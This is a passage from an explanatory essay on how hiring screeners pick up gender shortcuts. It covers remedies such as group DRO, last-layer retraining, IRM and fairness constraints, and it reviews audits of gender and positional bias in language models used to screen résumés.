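$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

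Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a record and computes the loss.
2. It raises the weight of that record's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters, with a larger step if the group's weight is high.

A screener that rejects good women has a high loss on them, so the method gives them more weight until the model improves. It needs the gender of every applicant in the training data, but not of new applicants. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified, which matters if a company has to infer some people's gender.

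On the accurate records, group DRO also leads to the rule that uses only the programming test. No rule based on gender and that test can be right about more than 80% of people in all four groups. On the unfair managers' records, group DRO gives qualified women a score of about 64%, which is enough to recommend them but slightly lower than with balancing. The method cannot detect that the 200 qualified women without a job offer are mislabeled, so it treats a high score for them as an error.

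With standard settings on the celebrity photographs, group DRO did no better on the worst group than ordinary training. The network had memorised nearly every training picture, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, which left little for group DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the network from fitting every picture, either by strongly penalising large weights or by ending training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group and 91.8% on average, compared with 25.0% and 94.6% for ordinary training.

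Models also lose more accuracy on new data in small groups than in large ones. In one model for the bird pictures, the gap between training and new data was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant, so that training would push the loss lower in small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures from 84.6% to 90.5%.

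Group DRO has the clearest advantage when the shortcut is mild. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" help with only a small share of the sentence pairs. Group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group there, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 64.8% for reweighting, which put too much weight on the rarest group and so reduced accuracy on the others. The same may apply to a screener if only a few words on a résumé reveal gender.

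### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the intended feature too but given it too little weight, as the tests with grey backgrounds showed. Kirichenko and colleagues used this finding to develop a remedy called deep feature reweighting. A developer first trains the network as usual on all the data, without group labels, then discards the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision. The developer then trains a new last layer on a much smaller set in which the four groups are equally common. The rest of the network stays frozen, so this second step is just a logistic regression and takes little computation.

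The balanced set should come from records the network has not trained on, because reusing training records works considerably worse. The researchers repeated the second step ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the results. They also added a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, because the balanced set was small compared with the number of features.

The table gives worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled in 2022, partly from earlier papers.

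| Method | Group labels it needs | Birds | Celebrities | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Subsampling | All records | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | Not given |
| Group DRO | All records | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out records only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

These scores are old, but the best results on the pictures have hardly improved since. Much of the later progress has been in reducing the need for group labels.

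The table's figure for ordinary training on the celebrity photographs is far below the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got. Much of the difference is probably because they tried 50 settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group labels should train on them instead of only using them to choose a model.

A company might have data on very few people for the second step. If it held out 200 of the 1,000 accurate records, about ten would be good women and ten poor men, so a balanced set, with ten people from each of the four groups, would have 40 people. A text model's last layer can easily have hundreds of features, and 40 people is a small sample for learning a weight for each one.

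The method also assumes that the network has already learned to recognise ability. LaBonte and Muthukumar say this assumption lacks theoretical justification, and in their theorem a very strong shortcut suppresses the intended rule. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

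Another remedy leaves the network unchanged. Vitry and colleagues split a trained image classifier's internal activity into a small number of "concepts", such as sea backgrounds or parts of birds. For each picture the classifier got wrong, they compute what change in this activity would correct the mistake. If the corrections usually add a concept to pictures the model wrongly left out of a class and remove it from pictures the model wrongly put in, the concept is probably a shortcut. They then suppress that concept whenever the model runs.

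This method needs ordinary labels but no group labels, and it raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on the bird pictures and 10.4 on the celebrity photographs. In the celebrity photographs, though, the concepts it found only partly matched gender, so a company that used it on a screener might improve results for women without being able to say exactly what had been removed. Vitry and colleagues tested it only on images. It also learns from mistakes, so it depends on the labels used to identify them.

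### Keeping only what holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, doesn't need anyone's gender. It needs records from several sources, such as offices or years, in which the shortcut's link to the label differs in strength. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes the aim as finding features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every source. That problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice researchers add a penalty to the loss:

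$$\min_{f}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the model's average loss in source $e$, and $w$ multiplies all the model's scores. The penalty measures whether a source's loss would fall if every score became slightly stronger or weaker. If it would, the model is not the best fit for that source. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

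Suppose a model gives men a score of $s$ and women $-s$, in log-odds, and gender matches the label in a share $q$ of an office's records. The derivative in the penalty works out as

$$s\,\big(\sigma(s)-q\big), \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The penalty is zero if $s=0$ or if $\sigma(s)=q$. The second condition gives a score of 2.20 at an office where gender matches the label 90% of the time, and 1.39 at one where it matches 80% of the time. Zero is the only score that avoids the penalty at both offices, so avoiding it means ignoring gender. A programming test that matches the label 80% of the time at both offices keeps its score of 1.39 without penalty.

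The original experiment used coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training sets, but its link to the label was reversed in the test set. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test. IRM scored 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test, fairly close to the 73.0% test score of a model given only grey versions of the digits.

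A company can't create suitable sources by splitting its records at random, because both halves would have the same link between gender and the label. It has to keep track of where each record came from, and the usual shuffling before a held-out test destroys that information. Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM behaved like ordinary training when the shortcut was equally strong in both sources. IRM started to reject the shortcut when its strength differed even slightly between sources, and larger differences generally helped more.

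They created those differences themselves. Across their nine tests with artificial shortcuts, IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the link reversed, and it also did much better on the biographies. They cite less encouraging earlier work with naturally occurring sources. IRM had no consistent advantage in a large benchmark, and in a study of sentence pairs it helped little when the sources were ordinary genres of text but more when researchers built the sources to differ in a known bias. They trained only the final layer of a network. A fully trained network has more freedom, so it might also satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

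The penalty is hard to set. In the film reviews with actors' names, a moderate $\lambda$ of 10 raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%, but the model still relied heavily on the names. A $\lambda$ of 100 removed most of that reliance, and accuracy fell to 70.4%.

Invariance also does not fix unfair labels. If managers at every office prefer men to the same degree, the link between gender and hiring is stable, so IRM does not penalize a model for using it. Adding a second office with fair managers makes that link unstable, but it also makes the link between qualification and hiring unstable, because the unfair managers hired 60% of qualified applicants and the fair ones would hire all of them.

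### Correcting for unfair labels

Balancing restored the merit rule on the unfair managers' records partly by luck. *Recovering from Biased Data* works out when a fairness constraint is guaranteed to do so. The constraint is equal opportunity, which requires a screener to recommend the same share of men with a positive label as of women with one:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\ \text{man}) = P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\ \text{woman})$$

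Here $Y$ is the recorded label and $\hat{Y}$ is the recommendation. The company trains a model to have the lowest error on its records among models that satisfy the constraint on those same records.

To see why this can work, suppose the managers hire all 250 qualified men and no unqualified men, but only 50 of the 250 qualified women.

| Rule | Hired men recommended | Hired women recommended | Accuracy on the record |
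|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Everyone who is qualified | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Ordinary training produces the rule that favors men. Under the constraint, a screener can't reject all the women unless it also rejects all the men, which would make it too inaccurate. The most accurate rule still allowed is the fair one.

The theorem covers less tidy cases. Let $r$ be the share of applicants who are women, $\eta$ the share of people whom even the best possible rule gets wrong, and $\nu$ the share of women's positive labels that the managers have turned negative. If this is the only bias, the constraint recovers the best rule when

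$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big] > 0$$

In the table's example, $r=0.5$, $\eta=0$ and $\nu=0.8$, so the left side is 0.2 and the condition holds. If the evidence is only as good as the programming test, $\eta$ is 0.2 and the left side falls to −0.04, so the lowest-error rule that satisfies the constraint is to recommend nobody. If $\eta$ is still 0.2 but women are only a third of the applicants, the left side is 0.17 and the fair rule again has the lowest error under the constraint. The method works better when the disadvantaged group is small because the men's sound records then have more influence.

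The proof assumes unlimited data and makes strong assumptions about people. It assumes that men and women are equally likely to be qualified, that the best rule makes mistakes equally often for both, and that the men's labels are sound. It also assumes that managers reject qualified women at random, regardless of what else is on their résumés. If managers mark down only mothers, for instance, the guarantee no longer applies.

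The original example breaks one of these assumptions because the managers also hired 50 unqualified men. The fair rule then recommends 83% of the hired men and 100% of the hired women, so it violates the constraint. If the company can choose at random among people with equal scores, the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint recommends every qualified man and five-sixths of the qualified women. That is much better than recommending no qualified women, but it is still unfair to women.

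Other fairness constraints are less dependable here. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and comparing those rates made the fair rule look biased in the earlier audit. Demographic parity requires the screener to recommend equal shares of the men and women in the records, which goes wrong when qualified women are missing from them. If half of each gender is qualified but half of the qualified women never entered the records, the best rule recommends half of the men and a third of the women.

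A company could also give women's positive labels more weight until their share of positive labels matches the men's. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that this corrects for either missing records or wrong labels, but not always for both together. For example, suppose a quarter of the men have a positive label, and there are 100 able and 300 less able women. Two-thirds of the less able women are missing from the records, and managers reject half of the able ones. The records then show 50 positive labels among 200 women, which is also a quarter, so the company would leave the weights unchanged. But half of the able women are still labeled "no", and with a little more bias, rejecting every woman would be the most accurate rule on the records.

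*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) later relaxed some of the assumptions. It proved that equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier for any distribution of data, provided that this classifier is fair and robust and the bias satisfies certain conditions. A company would still have to know a lot about how its managers were unfair before relying on the result.

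### Interviewing people unlike past hires

None of these methods can learn about people missing from the records, such as able women who applied to a company that hired no women. Li and colleagues propose collecting the missing evidence by interviewing some applicants because the model's predictions for them are uncertain.

They treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide the available plays between the machine with the best record so far and machines that have had few plays and might be better. An ordinary screener only ever plays the machine with the best record. Their alternative ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate, known as an upper confidence bound. In outline,

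$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{\mu}(x) + \alpha\,\hat{u}(x)$$

where $\hat{\mu}(x)$ is the predicted chance that the firm would hire the applicant after an interview, $\hat{u}(x)$ is the model's uncertainty about that prediction and $\alpha$ sets how much uncertainty counts. With $\alpha=1$, an applicant with a predicted chance of 27% and an uncertainty of 8 points scores 35, and ranks above one with 30% and 2 points. The result of the interview goes into the training data, so the model becomes less unsure about similar people. If they do badly, their scores drop.

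The researchers compared this model with the supervised screener and the recruiters at the Fortune 500 firm.

| Who chose | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised screener | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring screener | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring screener also chose a larger share of women than the recruiters did, although it had no target for any group. It gave more chances to people with unusual combinations of features, who were more often Black or Hispanic. It selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, even when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it. It also chose better candidates than a supervised model with a quota for each group.

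Exploration should also help when the applicants change. In simulations where groups' chances of being hired shifted over time, Li and colleagues found that exploring models learned about the change more effectively. A supervised screener that has stopped selecting a group's applicants for interviews gets no new data that could show they have improved.

This evidence comes from archival records rather than an experiment. The models could learn only from applicants whom the firm's recruiters had interviewed, and both models' hiring rates are estimates. The model that explored also had an estimated hiring rate five points lower than the supervised screener's.

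When the records are biased, the label is a bigger limitation. Li and colleagues label applicants as good if they meet the firm's own hiring criteria, whatever those are, and accept its offer. At the company with unfair managers, an exploring screener would send more women to interviews, where the managers would still reject 80% of the qualified ones. These new records would strengthen the model's prediction that women rarely get hired. Exploration fills gaps in the records, but it assumes that someone judges the new applicants fairly.

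### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Wick and colleagues argued in 2019 that making a model fairer need not make it less accurate, though many researchers assume it must. They added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and scored fairness-aware models on both the fair and the biased data. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of label and selection bias, concludes that the results support their claim, at least for biased labels.

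The two running examples show how much the results depend on the labels used for scoring. Each row below compares the model that prefers men with the fairer rule that replaces it.

| Situation | Change in accuracy on the old records | Change in accuracy at finding able people |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels, same mix of applicants | 90% to 80% | 90% to 80% |
| Accurate labels, able women become as common as able men | 90% to 80% | 50% to 80% |
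| Unfair managers' labels | 90% to 75% | 75% to 100% |

In every case, the fairer rule is less accurate on the company's old records. In the first row the loss is real, because gender did carry information about those people and the fairer rule stops using it. Sagawa and colleagues found a smaller loss of this kind on the celebrity photographs, where group DRO reduced average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9% but raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%. In the last row the loss is only apparent, because the fairer rule is right about the applicants where it disagrees with the managers.

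So the trade-off exists when the labels are accurate and the applicants stay the same, and it can disappear or reverse when either condition fails. Even then, not every fairness method is accurate on fair data. *How to be fair?* repeats a finding by Wick and colleagues that, apart from one semi-supervised model, the fairness-aware models they tested "all succumb to selection bias". It also reports that reweighting addressed selection bias but not label bias, although *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that a form of reweighting can address label bias. The results may differ because the proof assumes that managers make their unfair decisions at random, which may not be true in real data.

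A company can't tell from its old records which row of the table describes it, because the fairer rule scores worse on those records in all three rows. It needs other evidence. It could interview a random sample of the people its screener rejects, as Cowgill did with people the recruiters would have rejected, and have assessors judge them without knowing their gender.

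## Language models as screeners

An employer can now screen résumés without using its own hiring records, by giving a general-purpose language model a job advert and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. The model hasn't been trained on that employer's past decisions, so premise 1, that the records tie gender to the label, no longer applies in its original form. The model may still prefer one gender because of the other people's text it learned from, but the argument no longer predicts that it will prefer men.

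### Where a preference can come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This is ordinary training again, with the next word as the label:

$$\ell = -\ln P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If most engineers in a language model's training text are men, predicting "he" in a sentence about an engineer lowers the model's average loss. The model therefore learns which gender tends to go with which occupation. Learning this association is different from learning that men get hired more often or do the job better.

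Some of the associations concern age and experience rather than occupation. Stanford (2025) described a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that presented hypothetical women as younger and less experienced than men. Older men got higher ratings even when the starting information was the same. The researchers found similar stereotypes about older women in online images and videos.

Developers then post-train the model, usually on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, partly to make it less biased. This can weaken a preference for men, remove it or replace it with a preference for women. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models that score résumés and reported "reverse" gender bias, meaning bias against men, along with what it calls overdebiasing. Comparisons of models before and after post-training also suggest that gender has only a small effect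 at first, and that post-training makes the advantage for women several times larger.

The direction of the final preference depends on which influence is stronger, and that can differ between developers and between versions of the same model.

### Audits that change only the name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest audits. They took 6,007 entry-level American job postings and created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history and age, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone interview. The researchers tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs each. The table shows six of the results.

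| Model | Men's "yes" rate minus women's |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 points (not significant) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 points (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured men, but it gave both candidates the same answer in about 95% of pairs. In the other 2,577 pairs, it chose the man 1,750 times and the woman 827 times. Ten of the twelve newer models significantly favoured women, although Gemma's tiny gap is not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

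Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training has changed since 2023, first pushing models past neutrality and then bringing them closer to it. Models that favoured women also tended to favour Black candidates, which would make sense if the same training caused both. But the audit included only one model from 2023 and tested finished models without varying their training. It also used short structured profiles rather than full résumés, so the models had few cues besides the names.

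In a study using about 361,000 résumés, An and colleagues (2025) had already found a preference for women. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes the research as covering five leading models and recommends looking at combinations of gender and race. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit either favoured Black candidates or showed no racial gap, so the two audits agree more about gender than about race.

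Some screeners built on language models convert résumés and job descriptions into embeddings and look for close matches, instead of answering questions like a chatbot. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found significant gender and racial discrimination in some systems of this kind, especially against Black men. Keita and colleagues report that the three embedding models in that study favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for a chatbot also holds for a screener that matches embeddings.

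### Choosing between two candidates

The way an employer asks the question can also change how large the preference looks. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose the better-qualified candidate. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs could not favour either gender overall.

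Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model chose women significantly more often than men, and the same was true of the models' combined results in every profession except carpentry. When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, the figure rose to 58.9%.

The same models showed almost no preference when they rated one CV at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's average score was 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. The two results are compatible because a very slight preference can decide the outcome when a model has to pick between two almost equally good candidates. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so gender would probably matter less in a pool where some applicants were clearly better than others.

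The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, 27 points more often than the second, while the gap between women and men was about 14 points. If the two effects simply combine, a woman listed second would be chosen only about 43% of the time. An employer that always listed men first could therefore select more men than women, even with a model that prefers women.

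### Salaries and descriptive words

Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction when they asked models to estimate pay. They took 2,484 public résumés with no names and created male and female versions for each of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For example, GPT-4o-mini as a regular recruiter estimated $899 a year more for men.

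However, besides changing the names, titles and pronouns in these versions, the researchers had added stereotypical descriptions. A woman might be "empathetic" and a "people manager", while a man was "decisive" and a "technical lead". A model could reasonably predict that a technical lead earns more than a people manager, whatever the person's gender.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 300 of the résumés and four of the models, in which they also combined the man's name and pronouns with the woman's descriptions and the other way round. This let them split the gap into two parts:

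$$S_{\text{man, male wording}} - S_{\text{woman, female wording}} = E_{\text{identity}} + E_{\text{wording}}$$

Here $S$ is the average salary estimate. $E_{\text{identity}}$ is the effect of switching the name, title and pronouns, averaged over both kinds of wording. $E_{\text{wording}}$ is the effect of switching the descriptions, averaged over both identities.

The male wording raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male identity raised it for three of the four models in the regular recruiter role, but for only one of the four in the senior expert role. Where the effect of identity was large enough to detect, it made up a third to three-fifths of the gap. Some models clearly estimate higher pay for a man with the same résumé, but the result that all ten combinations favoured men depends partly on the added descriptions.

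A model can favor women when it recommends whom to interview or hire and still suggest lower salaries for them than for men. An audit that checks only the recommendations or only the salaries can therefore miss a bias in the other.

### A penalty for whichever gender is rare

A November 2026 study from Bocconi University in Milan, published in *PNAS*, offers the best explanation so far for these conflicting results. Elass (2024) had registered the plan two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Language models would write and screen CVs, and the researchers would tell the model that the jobseeker was a woman or a man, or say nothing about gender.

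The main experiment used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The researchers assigned gender at random and separated the effect of how a model wrote a résumé from that of how a model later judged it.

At the writing stage, the models wrote different résumés for men and women. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. Real differences between men's and women's careers could not explain this, because gender had been assigned at random. A jobseeker who mentions her gender to a writing tool may therefore get a résumé that reveals it, even if she deletes her name afterwards.

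At the screening stage, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the models penalised women in occupations where most workers are men, and men in occupations where most are women. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, described the gaps as small, at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations and an average of 1.6% in recommended pay, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

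Small differences in scores can still affect who gets an interview. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate's chance of passing the first filter was 4.8 percentage points lower. To see how this can happen, suppose that scores follow a bell curve and half of the men pass. Lowering women's scores by just 0.12 standard deviations would reduce their pass rate by 4.8 points:

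$$\Phi(0) - \Phi(-0.12) \approx 0.500 - 0.452 = 0.048$$

Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should check each occupation separately, because a system that is unfair to men in some occupations and to women in others would pass an audit based on averages. Bommasani and colleagues found the same problem with race in pymetrics's models, where disparities in individual positions disappeared in the pooled figures.

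### How far this reconciles the audits

A straight line is enough to show how the same model can seem to favour either gender. Let $w$ be the share of women in an occupation:

$$\text{women's advantage} = a + b\,(w - 0.5)$$

Here $a$ is the advantage women have in an evenly mixed occupation, and $b$ is how strongly the model follows the gender mix.

Suppose that $a$ is zero and $b$ is 10 points. Women then lose 4 points in an occupation that is 10% female and gain 4 points in one that is 90% female. An audit would correctly find a 2-point bias against women if the occupations it tested averaged 30% women, and a 2-point bias in their favour if those occupations averaged 70%.

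Other research also suggests that $b$ is positive. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose women more often in professions with more women (correlation 0.48). Rozado also cites Lippens (2024), who audited ChatGPT and found gender bias in roles that were unusual for the candidate's gender.

The value of $a$ is harder to explain. It seems close to zero in the Bocconi study, but the models Rozado tested favoured women even in professions that are mostly male. A penalty for the rarer gender can't produce that result by itself. It also can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit, because both models evaluated candidates for the same jobs.

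$b$ may come mostly from general text, which links occupations to genders, and $a$ mostly from post-training, which can shift a model towards women in every occupation. This would fit many of the results, but none of these audits tested it. Rozado leaves open whether the preference comes from the original text, post-training or something else. Models showed a much clearer preference when forced to choose between two similar CVs than when rating them separately. In the Bocconi study, the results also varied with the model and with how the candidate's gender was indicated.

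### Asking a model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In the Bocconi study, according to Carrasco Farré, asking the models to be neutral made almost no difference, while asking them to favour women changed scores by more than 20%, over seven times the 2.7% gap in the most segregated occupations. He adds that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

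Keita and colleagues partly tested the same idea with their senior HR expert role. The prompt described someone with training in ethics or fairness who used standardised methods to assess pay. All five models still gave the male versions higher average estimates in this role. The gap was larger than in the regular recruiter role for some models and smaller for others.

An instruction against bias may work in a simple test and then fail in use. Keita and colleagues summarise an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which simple instructions of this kind stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A company therefore needs to test the full prompt it will use, including any description of the company and the job.

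In one experiment, Rozado replaced the names on the CVs with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label equally often to the CVs that had carried men's and women's names. The models then chose both genders equally often, which confirms that the names caused the earlier preference. But hiding names worked mostly because the prompts for writing the CVs had banned gender cues, leaving little else to reveal a gender. Real résumés contain many other cues, so the experiment does not show that deleting names from them would work.

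Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal values instead of its instructions. The method looks for a direction in those values that separates male from female candidates, then gives every candidate the same position along it. In a simple form, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v + c\,v$$

where $h$ is the list of internal values for a résumé, $v$ is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and $c$ is a fixed middle value. After the edit, $h'\cdot v = c$ for every applicant, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell men from women. Karvonen and Marks found that this reduced bias even in the realistic settings where instructions had failed.

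This kind of edit needs no hiring records or retraining, but it does need access to the model's internal values, which an employer renting a closed model usually does not have. It can also miss information about gender that the model encodes in other directions.

### Sensitivity to gender and shortcut learning

The paired tests that change only a name or pronoun show that a model uses gender, but the audits don't show whether it uses gender as a shortcut. Their candidates have no record of job performance, so nobody can measure a model's accuracy or check whether it falls when the link between gender and ability changes.

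The Bocconi result comes closest to showing shortcut learning. A penalty that follows the gender mix of an occupation suggests that the models rely on a correlation they learned from text about who works in that occupation. This correlation does not show whether a woman with an electrician's qualifications is a worse electrician than a man with the same ones. If many more women became electricians, a model trained on older text might keep marking them down, as a model relying on a shortcut would. But the study did not test what happens when occupations change.

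The preference for women in other audits could also be a shortcut, if it came from post-training. Developers who check only for discrimination against women would see good results both from a model that ignores gender and from one that favours women. This is speculative, because none of the audits examined how developers chose or tested the training. The preference for the first CV is only sensitivity to an irrelevant feature, since Rozado presented every pair in both orders, so position carried no information about merit.

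A better test would use applicants who were hired independently of the screener and whose later performance is known. Researchers could then measure the model's worst-group accuracy. To look for a shortcut, they could vary how common each group is in the occupation and in the training text, then compare the results.

Evidence from commercial products is even scarcer, because most audits use the researchers' own prompts. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling is not a finding that the software discriminates. They also report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software.

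### Training on an employer's past decisions

An employer can bring back the original problem by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on the employer's own records with "hired" as the label. No published experiment seems to have done this with a company's real hiring decisions and measured the effect on men and women. The closest evidence comes from simpler models built on top of language models. Isley and colleagues' models picked up about nine-tenths of the bias added to their labels, and Grunenwald and colleagues' models learned to use gender to identify professions.

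A model that starts out favouring women would not necessarily be safe. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 1,000 records in which gender matches the label 90% of the time. In the earlier example with the same numbers, the pull towards men on a neutral model's gender weight was 400. For a model that starts by taking 0.2 off men's log-odds and adding 0.2 to women's, it is

$$1{,}000\,\big(0.9 - \sigma(-0.2)\big) \approx 450$$

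The initial preference for women therefore makes the first correction stronger. If the model has no other useful evidence, training keeps pushing it in both cases until it adds 2.20 for a man. A large model might not get that far in a short round of fine-tuning, and it might also learn to use other evidence. But the company can't rely on an audit of the original model, because fine-tuning can reverse the preference that the audit found.

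A language model can also learn from hiring outcomes that the employer puts in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which language models played a hiring game. The models assigned candidates to jobs and then learned whether each hire had succeeded. The candidates came from four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all were equally likely to succeed in any job.

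The models nevertheless developed stereotypes about the groups, more readily than people who had played the same game. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) reports that the models came to sort the groups into different kinds of job. The groups were invented, so the models could not have learned these particular stereotypes from their training text.

Too little exploration could explain how this happens. Suppose each hire succeeds half the time, and a model tries one doctor from each group. The chance that at least one group fails its first trial is

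$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$$

If the model never hires another doctor from that group, it gets no evidence that the first failure was bad luck. Li and colleagues designed their exploring screener to avoid this problem.

The stereotypes did not hurt the models' performance in the game, because every group was equally good at every job. In real hiring, they would keep able people out of jobs that the model had learned not to recommend them for. An employer that shows a screener the results of its recommendations could create the same kind of stereotypes about men and women, even if the employer's earlier records were fair.
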